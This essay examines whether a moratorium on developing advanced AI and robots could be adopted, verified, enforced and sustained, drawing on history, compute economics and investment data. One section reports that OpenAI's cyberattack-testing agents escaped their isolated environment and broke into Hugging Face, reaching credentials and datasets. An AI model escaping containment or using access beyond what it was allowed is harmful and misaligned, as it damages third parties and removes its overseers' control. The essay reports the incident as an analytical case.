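# Feasibility of a Moratorium on Developing Advanced Computers and Robots

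## What would a moratorium on advanced computers and robots stop?

A moratorium is an agreed or ordered stop to a defined activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. "Halt" and "pause" mean the same thing. In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately lower pace, which some companies call "pacing". Campaigners have proposed both moratoriums and slowdowns for artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing whose programs now write, reason, plan and steer robots. People who sign Team Human's petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, ask only for a "global slowdown through international agreements". Others want the most advanced work to stop altogether.

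Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would already be holding AI back considerably, but is fairly pessimistic about national regulation and more so about anything international. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic, though the essay gives only the author's own views.

People with such doubts often argue more broadly that nobody can stop the development of advanced computers and robots. They reason that engineers already build machines whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, and that companies, industries and governments want more of them.

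Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, wrote that computers were already making decisions their designers could not foresee, and concluded that machines able to weigh moral considerations would become a technological necessity. *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, in Philosophy Now, argues that either engineers build moral decision-making into autonomous machines or society must stop those machines from spreading into more activities, including weapons and household service. Wallach left open the option of stopping. He asked which dangers might require researchers to give up a line of work, and cited the computer scientist Jordan Pollack's remark that computing needs so much infrastructure that people could stop a future threat by interfering with the manufacturing supply chain. If Pollack was right, even unpredictable machines in high demand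 can be easy to interrupt.

### From chips to robots

Whether he was right depends on how developers build these systems. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, inside a program that turns an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. To train the model, the developer gathers an enormous body of text and other data and has the model guess the next fragment trillions of times. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In a later stage, called post-training, the developer rewards the model for useful answers or finished tasks. The engineers choose the data and the procedure, but they must find out afterwards, largely by testing, what the numbers encode, so the model's behavior is hard to predict.

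All this takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of training data.

A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion fragments therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Analysts usually measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in such work. Ten thousand H100s would take nearly a year to train the model, and a hundred thousand would take about five weeks. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the same range, 10,000 to 100,000 chips, for training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

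Barnett points out that a finished model can run on a cluster of only a few chips, far fewer than it took to train. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter and nobody can recall.

Robots come at the end of this chain. When Wallach wrote, most robot engineers were working on getting their machines to cross a room without bumping into the walls. Developers now train models on camera images and records of movement to turn spoken instructions into commands for motors. Such a robot's control system depends on the same chips and data centres as a chatbot, but its motors, gears, batteries and sensors come from other manufacturers. The same is true of autonomous weapons, which select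 and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

### The activities a halt could stop

Governments or companies could break the chain at several points, and the points differ greatly in what they leave running.

Chip factories are the narrowest point at which a moratorium could act. According to Barnett, a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the fast memory and lithography machines those plants need. Halting production there would cut off the supply of chips to future data centres, but every chip already sold could stay in use. A ban on new data centres would also leave existing chips running. It might not even limit the largest training runs for some time, since owners could move existing chips to them from other jobs.

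Most of the detailed proposals would therefore restrict training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would prevent any training run above an agreed size. Barnett describes a fuller version, in which states forbid runs above a compute threshold and gather all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using the models they already have, so such a halt would be much narrower than a ban on AI, let alone on computers.

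A compute threshold does not restrict algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets the same compute yield a more capable model. This progress comes from people thinking and running experiments, many of them small. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who want a long worldwide halt, included restrictions on research in their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They did so reluctantly. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but admit that the ban within AI might have to be fairly broad.

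A moratorium could also ban the release of new models. A company would then keep its new model internal, which protects the public from misuse but not from dangers caused by what the model does in the laboratory. Barnett counts a system as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, and a model can do that without being released.

If a dangerous model already exists, stopping further training comes too late to contain it, and its use must be restricted instead. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the same institute, therefore separates limits on training, post-training and inference, which is the running of a finished model. Inference is the hardest to restrict because it needs so few chips. Timing matters more here than the strictness of the rules, because a threshold that would have been sufficient before a dangerous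 model appeared may be nearly irrelevant afterwards.

Making robots is a separate activity from training the models that control them, so a cap on training would limit the models without restricting robot production. A ban on manufacturing robots would still allow model development, and it would need a definition of "robot" that covers the worrying machines but excludes appliances such as dishwashers.

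### Who would have to stop

A company can stop its own work on its own authority, but it cannot stop its competitors. A country can bind every company in its territory, and may be able to restrict companies abroad if it controls equipment that nobody else makes. Barnett warns, however, that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and infers that lasting restraint of almost any kind needs international verification. Nearly all developers of frontier models are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafters want global enforcement, because they believe that any actor who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone.

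The number of parties that must agree to a halt depends on what it stops. A halt on new chips might need only a few governments, those with the right factories on their territory. Stopping the largest training runs would also require the agreement of those who own big clusters. A halt on research might not need the consent of every university, since Barnett thinks the number of people who can meaningfully advance the frontier is still fairly small. If a model's weights are already public, there is no obvious limit to who would have to agree.

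### Calls for a halt since 1863

People called for a halt to machines long before anything like AI existed. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, later the author of *Erewhon*, who had been reading Darwin and thought machines were evolving faster than their makers. *Darwin Among the Machines* proposed "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine of every sort. The letter is at least half a joke (it identifies a rudimentary organ on the bowl of a tobacco pipe), but it does answer the objection that such a war is impossible. Butler wrote that if the war is impossible, "the mischief is already done" and our servitude has begun. This answer does not help much, since people who are already enslaved still cannot win the war. His earlier remark that machines depend entirely on people to reproduce is more useful, and Pollack's point about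 the supply chain applies the same idea to factories.

Donald Michie, who founded much of British AI research at Edinburgh, was open to a more modest moratorium. In 1972 he brought a small group of researchers to Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) recounts that they listed "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence" among the dangers, then signed a conclusion that committed them to nothing. Michie later went further. He noted that Britain's Medical Research Council had recently supported a six-month moratorium on a line of genetic engineering that might have produced a virulent new microbe. He said he would "certainly support such a 'holding operation'" if machine intelligence ever raised legitimate concerns of that sort. He had in mind a short pause confined to one area of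 research.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought the condition was close to being met. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He acknowledged that this would be difficult because corporations were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and because the civil uses could not be separated from the dangerous ones. Checking compliance, he thought, would be a hard problem but "not an unsolvable" one, and he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as proof that a state could give up a dangerous technology. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, called the idea unrealistic.

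Joy also predicted that the new technologies would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. So far, the training of AI models has fit Pollack's view better, because it uses tens of thousands of chips from a few plants. Joy's description fits rather well once a model exists, because its weights are a file that can be copied.

After a 2013 call for a moratorium on autonomous weapons and a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, the largest appeal so far came on 22 October 2025. The signatories of Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which nobody should lift until two conditions hold: there must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". By superintelligence the organisers, a non-profit group,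 mean AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". (Since September 2026 the White House has used the word for all AI, which is not what the signatories want to prohibit.)

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the Statement's signatories. The Future of Life Institute also reported signatures from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One count on the Statement's page was 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The latest figure is 134,015, from a list of open letters that the Future of Life Institute updated in March 2026 or later.

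The text is a single sentence that sets no compute threshold and names nobody to judge when the scientists agree. Nobody can say in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government that wanted to comply would have to ban something cruder and easier to measure. Because of this uncertainty, the drafters in Berkeley recommend setting such limits conservatively. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Speaking for the institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the talk of pacing and coordination and added that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

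### Four tests of feasibility

To be practical, a moratorium has to be adopted, verified, enforced and sustained. Whether it would be a good idea is a separate question, except that people who think it a bad one will not sign.

A moratorium is adopted when the parties whose agreement it needs have agreed. Signatures contribute to adoption only if they influence the owners of large computing clusters or the governments with authority over them. Demand for the machines has its most direct effect on adoption, because buyers and sellers are among those who must agree to the moratorium or submit to it.

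Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. As Joy pointed out, verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from permitted work. A nuclear test shakes the ground and leaves radioactivity behind, but a data centre that trains a forbidden model can look, from the road, exactly like one that answers customers' questions.

Enforcement concerns what happens to a party that cheats. Governments worry most about a breakout, in which a party to the agreement secretly resumes banned development. The other parties then have a response window, the time they have to detect the breakout and respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. They might use diplomatic or economic pressure, or threaten force, but a response that comes after the window has closed deters nobody.

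Endurance means that the halt lasts long enough to serve its purpose. Six months was enough for the geneticists in Michie's example, while the Berkeley drafters contemplate decades. Any fixed limit on compute would become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a run one twenty-seventh the size would achieve the same capability after three years. Barnett therefore expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

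## Does it matter that engineers already build machines they cannot fully predict?

In 2007, Wallach tried to recruit engineers and philosophers to machine ethics, a field that tries to build moral judgement into machines, by arguing that computers were already making decisions their designers could not foresee. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) had made much the same case in *Why Machine Ethics?*, writing that autonomous systems "are coming whether we like it or not". They asked whether work on "artificial moral agents", machines that weigh right and wrong, should wait until somebody had settled who was responsible for the harm such machines do, but left the question open. If engineers proved unable to manage such agents, they thought, people should rely on them less and intervene more.

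The last chapter of *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, discusses a ban, and Wallach (2010) reprints several passages from it. The two expected legislatures to face demands to restrict research, or even to ban the development of sophisticated AI, long before anyone had to decide whether robots have rights. They did not endorse those demands. They wrote that the public welcomes scientific progress but is also confused and anxious about what future technologies might do to human identity and community, and that lawmakers would struggle to separate problems that need action from those based on speculation. They expected politics to influence which research governments outlaw more than any assessment of the machines' intelligence would. In that passage they worried that people would demand a ban on speculative grounds, but they did not argue that a ban would be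 impossible. Those grounds are much less speculative now than they were in 2009.

### Why prediction fails

Allen and colleagues attributed this unpredictability to the way companies build computers. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a machine, separate firms make its parts, and perhaps no single person or group understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Because this problem comes from scale, a patient enough engineer could still hope to read the code. If a hand-written program refuses a payment, for example, someone can find the line responsible. A trained model's decisions depend on its parameters instead, and researchers can so far trace only part of what those do.

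Developers therefore test their models, but they can try only a sample of the possible inputs. A 20-word instruction drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. Testers have to assume that the model will behave in untried situations much as it did in the tried ones, and this assumption is weakest where a situation resembles nothing in the training data.

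Allen once ran into a mild case of this at a petrol station. He had driven from Texas to California and first used one of his credit cards near the Pacific coast, where the pump rejected it. The card company's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious because it was almost 2,000 miles from his home and he had not used the card along the way. The rule was sensible but did not fit this case, whether the system's designers wrote it or the system learned it.

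Systems also surprise people when they interact. In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2015) gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where three components failed at the same moment. The engineers had planned for each failure but had never considered that combination. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents", which happen although nobody has done anything wrong. Dangerous combinations are easy to miss because a plant with 1,000 components has about 166 million possible combinations of three. Software can also make failures unfold faster. In the American power blackout of 2003, an example that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Machines* takes from the book it reviews, control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures that left people almost no time to intervene.

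Unpredictability alone does not make a machine dangerous. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) observe that the designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know which move it will make next, but this worries nobody because the program can only play Go. They conclude that engineers can handle complexity by restricting where a machine works, much as people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly criticises Wallach and Allen for passing over the alternatives to autonomy. A lift, for example, is in effect a driverless train, but it needs no way of choosing whom to run over because the shaft keeps people off the track.

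### The break-in at Hugging Face

Containment works only while it holds, and in July 2026 it failed at OpenAI. The company was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in an isolated environment and reduced their usual refusals for the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on 21 July that the models had reached the open internet and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had warned the week before that a breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*.

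*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached internal credentials, a database, some source code and five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped, though Dubach cautions that this does not prove the agents lacked the access to make them. OpenAI had asked its models to look for ways to attack, so it expected attacks, but it had not foreseen the target. The five datasets appeared to be related to benchmark material used to test AI, which would be consistent with the agents looking for help with their own test.

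The break-in weakens the comparison with AlphaGo. A Go program can only make moves within the game, whereas an agent that can browse, write code and use other people's software can act in many other ways, and it is usually confined by more software. Customers want such agents because they can act almost anywhere, so restricting one enough to make it as harmless as AlphaGo would remove much of the reason for building it.

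### Is it already too late?

A halt may look pointless if engineers already build machines they cannot fully predict. An older version of this argument is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. A technology is easy to control early in its life, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time people find out, it is so entrenched that control is extremely difficult. Wallach rejects this as "simplistic binary logic" and holds that every technology passes through inflection points, when a small intervention can eventually lead to a very different result. One of his examples is the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision that nobody could patent human genes, made when people believed that 44 per cent of them were already patented. This example makes his argument look a little stronger than it is, because a court can void a patent by ruling but cannot recall a file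 that thousands of people have copied.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a more exact way to ask what is too late. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which comes with each gain in capability. The chance of catastrophe in a given month is then roughly

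danger = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, "speed" is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The function h gives the danger of use at that level of capability, and k gives the danger of each further gain. A halt on development sets the speed to zero. The training term disappears. The danger of use remains, frozen at the level of the best existing model, and falls as safety researchers learn more.

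So the objection is right about the models that exist and wrong about the ones that do not. A halt on training in August 2026 would have done nothing about the models that broke into Hugging Face, which already existed. It would have kept OpenAI from training stronger successors to them, and it would also have spared everyone the danger of later using those successors. In Gan's illustrative scenario this second saving is large. Unrestrained development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months, half of the danger comes from use and half from training, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest. (The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents it as a scenario and not an estimate.)

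A long halt is itself risky, because the existing models stay in use throughout. In Gan's calibration, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger to about 36 per cent of what it was. Suppose the frozen models start with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month. If the research continues, even an endless halt carries a total risk of about 11 per cent. If safety knowledge does not improve, a ten-year halt carries a risk of about 70 per cent. These figures assume that each safety discovery protects every model in use, which is too hopeful for open-weight models, since their users can ignore the discoveries.

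Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the claim that moral machines are inevitable, which is different from the claim that it is too late to stop them. They describe Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is at risk of a heart attack. The human operator still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that computers may well be bound to enter such life-and-death settings, but that people don't have to let them make the moral decisions. They wanted development of commercial moral machines to pause until its advocates gave good reasons for it. Wallach and Allen had started from the same unpredictability and concluded that engineers should build moral machines.

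### What would the law forbid?

A moratorium on machines that their makers cannot fully predict would forbid far too much. Allen and colleagues thought unpredictability was common among the computers of 2006, so the ban might cover credit card fraud checks and power station control software as well as AlphaGo. A ban on machines that could cause harm would also be too broad. Some machine ethicists hold that any autonomous robot able to harm its user needs moral reasoning, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if leaking personal data counts as harm, that group includes phones, fridges and kettles.

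Lawmakers could instead name a specific act, such as breaking into other people's computers, which most countries already forbid. But to ban the development of machines capable of that act, someone would have to identify those machines in advance, and a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The same weights could also be harmless in one setup and dangerous in another. OpenAI's models had been adjusted to refuse less, and Dubach stresses that the incident involved an entire agent system, including its tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring.

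In a book excerpt published in Salon, Wallach notes that a landmine is already autonomous, and that the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome can intercept incoming missiles before anyone has time to decide. Whether such a system counts as defensive may depend on where it is aimed. A switch or a few lines of code may determine whether a weapon waits for a person's approval, and its owner can change either after an inspection.

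Wallach therefore put little faith in inspections. He proposed a principle that machines should not make decisions about killing humans, with responsibility falling on any party that deploys them, partly because such weapons act unpredictably. The principle avoids the problem of definition because it depends on who made the decision, but a court can usually establish that only after the event.

The sceptics are largely right that a ban on development must rely on a proxy. The ban has to work before any harm occurs, so officials need a feature they can measure in advance, such as the amount of computing used in training. This does not make a ban unworkable. Traffic law uses blood alcohol in the same way. The limit catches some drivers who would have got home safely and misses others who are sober but exhausted, yet it is still useful. A limit on training would likewise stop some harmless large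 models and let some dangerous small ones through. Rules on use have less need of a proxy, because a regulator can specify where an agent may not act without supervision.

### A reason that rivals share

Unlike a weapon that reliably obeys its owner, a machine that nobody can fully predict endangers its owner as well as the owner's enemies. This could give rival governments a common reason to stop. In Gan's model of an agreement on that basis, when both leading countries pause, each faces a lower risk of catastrophe and neither loses ground to the other. But each still has an incentive to continue in secret, and a race remains possible even though both would do better without one. The break-in at Hugging Face was somewhat similar on a small scale, because one AI company's test did damage at another without any enemy being involved.

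Governments may still draw opposite lessons from the same event. According to Axios, OpenAI argued after the breach that models with these skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. A defence ministry could similarly decide that it needs such a model before its rival has one. Uncertainty also makes it easy for each side to believe that its own engineers are more careful than the other's.

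Armed forces have already had to consider whether it matters that a machine is unpredictable. Commanders have an interest in weapons they can control, and in a 2013 poll of a thousand Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 70 per cent of respondents on active military service rejected fully autonomous weapons, compared with 55 per cent of all respondents. The US Department of Defense had issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. Wallach, writing in Salon, counts eight mentions in it of the aim of minimising failures that could lead to unintended engagements or loss of control, but the department still kept the option of building the weapons. Wallach adds that during the war against al-Qaeda, the US defence secretary sent second-generation drones into service before they had been fully tested, because military and political needs took priority over testing.

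## How strong is the demand for these machines?

Sceptics of a halt also argue that too many companies, factories and governments want these machines for anyone to stop their development. Demand is certainly large. Some of the most profitable companies in history now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, mostly because of AI. But buyers who are content with existing machines would lose little from a ban on developing stronger ones, so the strength of the argument depends a good deal on which machines buyers want.

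### Money for chips and data centres

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the 2026 infrastructure spending of five technology giants at up to $828 billion. Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, report that estimates of 2027 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $495 billion in September 2025 to $1.13 trillion by October 2026. Slok and most of the others work for the investment firm Apollo, which has an interest in the boom, but their historical comparison is useful. American railway building took about 2.3 per cent of national output a year between 1865 and 1890, and telecoms took 1.1 per cent around the turn of this century. The AI build-out comes to 1.9 per cent a year for 2022 to 2029, which is partly a forecast.

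The same five companies have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total slightly overstates the commitment to AI because it includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

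Much of the money goes to one supplier, Nvidia. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it earned $65.3 billion in profit on revenue of $115.8 billion, which was about twice its revenue a year earlier. Data centres supplied 93 per cent of the revenue, and the company expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A manufacturer can keep 56 per cent of its revenue as profit only if customers want its product very badly. Prices have also risen. Computers and related equipment had been getting cheaper for decades until the AI boom, but their prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter, according to the economist Dean Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026).

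The companies that buy the chips are counting on demand from their own customers, and only some of that demand has appeared. Сизов (2026), in *У гурті інвесторів у штучний інтелект з'явилися сумніви у вартості інфраструктури*, a Ukrainian article about investors' doubts, reports that revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose 39 per cent. Amazon as a whole still spent $42.4 billion more cash over 12 months than it brought in, after a surplus of $14.8 billion the year before. The popularity of the AI answers in Alphabet's search engine is hurting its search advertising, which earns about half its revenue. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* puts the financial return from AI so far at zero for American companies outside the technology sector.

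### Does American growth depend on it?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. If growth depends on AI investment, few governments would risk a recession by halting AI development.

Estimates of AI's share of US economic growth vary widely. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put it at a third. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes to AI investment about 1.3 percentage points of the economy's roughly 2 per cent growth over three quarters. Both figures can be misleading, because gross domestic product measures only domestic production. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 for the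 investment and subtract $30,000 for the import. Economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) does this subtraction for the third quarter and finds that imports of computers and semiconductors roughly cancel the boost from investment in computers and software.

This arithmetic leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States, and the effect of rising share prices on spending. Baker points out that consumption grew at a rate of 3.8 per cent in the quarter, although total wages had risen only 0.6 per cent over the year after inflation. Baker suspects that richer households are spending their stock market gains. So a halt on new chips would probably do less direct damage to American output than the investment figures imply, and more damage through construction and share prices.

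### Robots in factories

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The federation's press releases are upbeat, but the figures vary by country.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
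|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% |

China accounts for almost all the growth. Outside China, about 246,000 robots were installed in 2025, almost exactly as many as in 2024. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations of new robots in the European Union fell by 11 per cent, although the International Federation of Robotics counted more than 700,000 robots in use there, the most ever.

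Labour shortages are a common explanation for the demand, and a plausible one over decades. The International Federation of Robotics expects ageing populations, and the return of manufacturing to countries where workers are scarce and expensive, to raise annual installations to 806,000 by 2029. But shortages do not explain 2025 very well, since Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world and installed a fifth fewer robots than the year before. From one year to the next, demand seems to depend more on what factories are making. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that carmakers in China installed 38 per cent more robots than in 2024, and the metal and machinery industry 44 per cent more. Outside factories, sales of professional service robots, which do jobs such as cleaning and transport, grew by 24 per cent, according to the federation's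 *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent*.

### Armed forces and governments

Military demand is growing from a smaller base. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command to bring together the armed forces' drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November schedules it to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but the memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

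The Pentagon has requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme for the 2027 fiscal year. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks this down into $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defend against them, $13.5 billion to supply forces under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for institutions and staff. Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more as a single investment in autonomous and robotic systems, and talks of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions later. These are requests, and Congress may grant less. The $53.6 billion would be under 4 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that, according to Baker, the administration wants for all the armed forces.

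The sums include weapons that are not strictly autonomous, such as drones that soldiers steer by radio and whose targets they choose, so they do not measure demand for autonomous weapons alone. Armed forces want these weapons largely because they are cheap. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes a move from costly conventional weapons to cheaper systems that use AI. But autonomy becomes more valuable as the number of drones rises, because no army can train a pilot for each of a million drones.

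China's government has made robots part of its industrial policy. Xinhua quotes the federation's president as saying that China began a national robotics strategy ten years ago, and that its plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses and treats robots as a source of economic growth. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have also put public money into AI and chips. A government that has told its voters a technology will make the country richer would find it awkward to sign a treaty against it.

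### How demand turns into resistance

A company that has signed a 30-year lease on a data centre owes the rent whether or not it has a new model to run there. If the $1.3 trillion of future leases fell due evenly over 20 years, the five tenants would owe $65 billion a year. Meta has over $800 billion of commitments, a little under half of it for leases that have not begun. If the courts released the tenants from these leases, the loss would pass to the landlords and their banks. How hard the tenants fought a halt would depend on its form. Under a cap on large training runs, they could still use the buildings for other work, such as answering customers' questions, but a ban on new data centres would hurt them far more.

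When technology companies raise money from investors, more people have a stake in the companies' future revenue. Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026) describes Meta's plan to raise $97.5 billion, which would be a record, and a bond sale of about $25 billion that Microsoft was reportedly preparing. Buyers of those shares and bonds will have a reason to oppose any rule that reduces that revenue.

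Many other people already own the shares, often through a pension fund and without having chosen them. The Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology companies, lost more than $2 trillion in October 2026 only because investors doubted that AI would pay off soon enough. An actual halt would presumably cause larger losses. In September, chip shares fell after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, but investors soon stopped worrying about it (Prior, 2026, *Wall Street Dismisses AI Slowdown Fears*). If investors have priced shares on the assumption that no halt will come, a halt would make prices fall more steeply, and a finance minister might oppose a halt for that reason without holding any opinion about AI.

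Companies can turn these losses into political pressure. A firm that expects a rule to cost it billions can afford to spend many millions on lobbyists and campaign advertising, and the builders, chip suppliers and power companies that depend on its orders have lobbyists of their own. In the United States, they would already have some politicians on their side. Donald Trump dismissed the industry leaders who warned about AI as "negative forces", and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, feared that regulation might let China win, according to *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse article published by Geo News.

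Johnson's fear does not depend on money. Governments want AI partly to avoid relying on a rival for it, and a halt would freeze countries in their present, very unequal positions. Slok and colleagues put the capacity of data centres in 2025 at 52 gigawatts in the United States, 28 in China and 17 in Europe. A European government might reasonably ask whether a halt on new data centres would leave it permanently dependent on American ones. Negotiators could let the countries that are behind catch up to an agreed level, but this would mean building more data centres under an agreement meant to stop their construction.

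### Pressure in the other direction

The October losses can also be used to argue for a halt. Investors sold shares because Alphabet, Amazon and Meta kept raising their spending forecasts, and the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the money may never be recovered. Each company spends partly to keep the others from getting ahead, so a rule that stopped them all at once would save each a great deal of money without giving its rivals an advantage. In September the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call, though none of the three was willing to slow down alone. Shareholders would like their companies to spend less, but they bought the shares hoping for profits from models that a halt would prevent.

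Companies also worry about being sued. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Anthropic to stop pretending that its motives for a slowdown were "purely altruistic", since it faced enormous liability if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks meant this as an accusation, but if he is right, it is encouraging, because a company that fears ruinous damages will want to be careful even if its managers care only about money. However, courts usually award damages for harm that has occurred, so liability first affects how companies use and sell the models they have. It discourages a company from training a stronger model only if the company expects to be caught, to lose in court and to still exist when it has to pay.

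The public also has reasons to resent the AI boom. According to Baker, it is drawing construction workers and materials away from other building, and mortgage rates have risen by more than a percentage point in a year. Baker says many people blame AI spending for the rise, but is not sure they are right. House building fell at a rate of 3.3 per cent in the third quarter. Data centres also use a growing share of electricity, so households can blame them for their bills, and workers may fear that the machines will replace them. If Baker is right that wages have barely kept ahead of prices, most people see little in return.

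This anger would not necessarily lead people to support a halt on development. A town that objects to a data centre may be satisfied when the company builds it in the next county, and cheaper electricity would resolve a household's complaint about its bills without slowing AI. People who fear for their jobs have a better reason to support a halt, but it would protect them only from machines that do not exist yet, because models and factory robots that can already do their work would still be on sale after the treaty was signed.

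### Existing machines or stronger ones?

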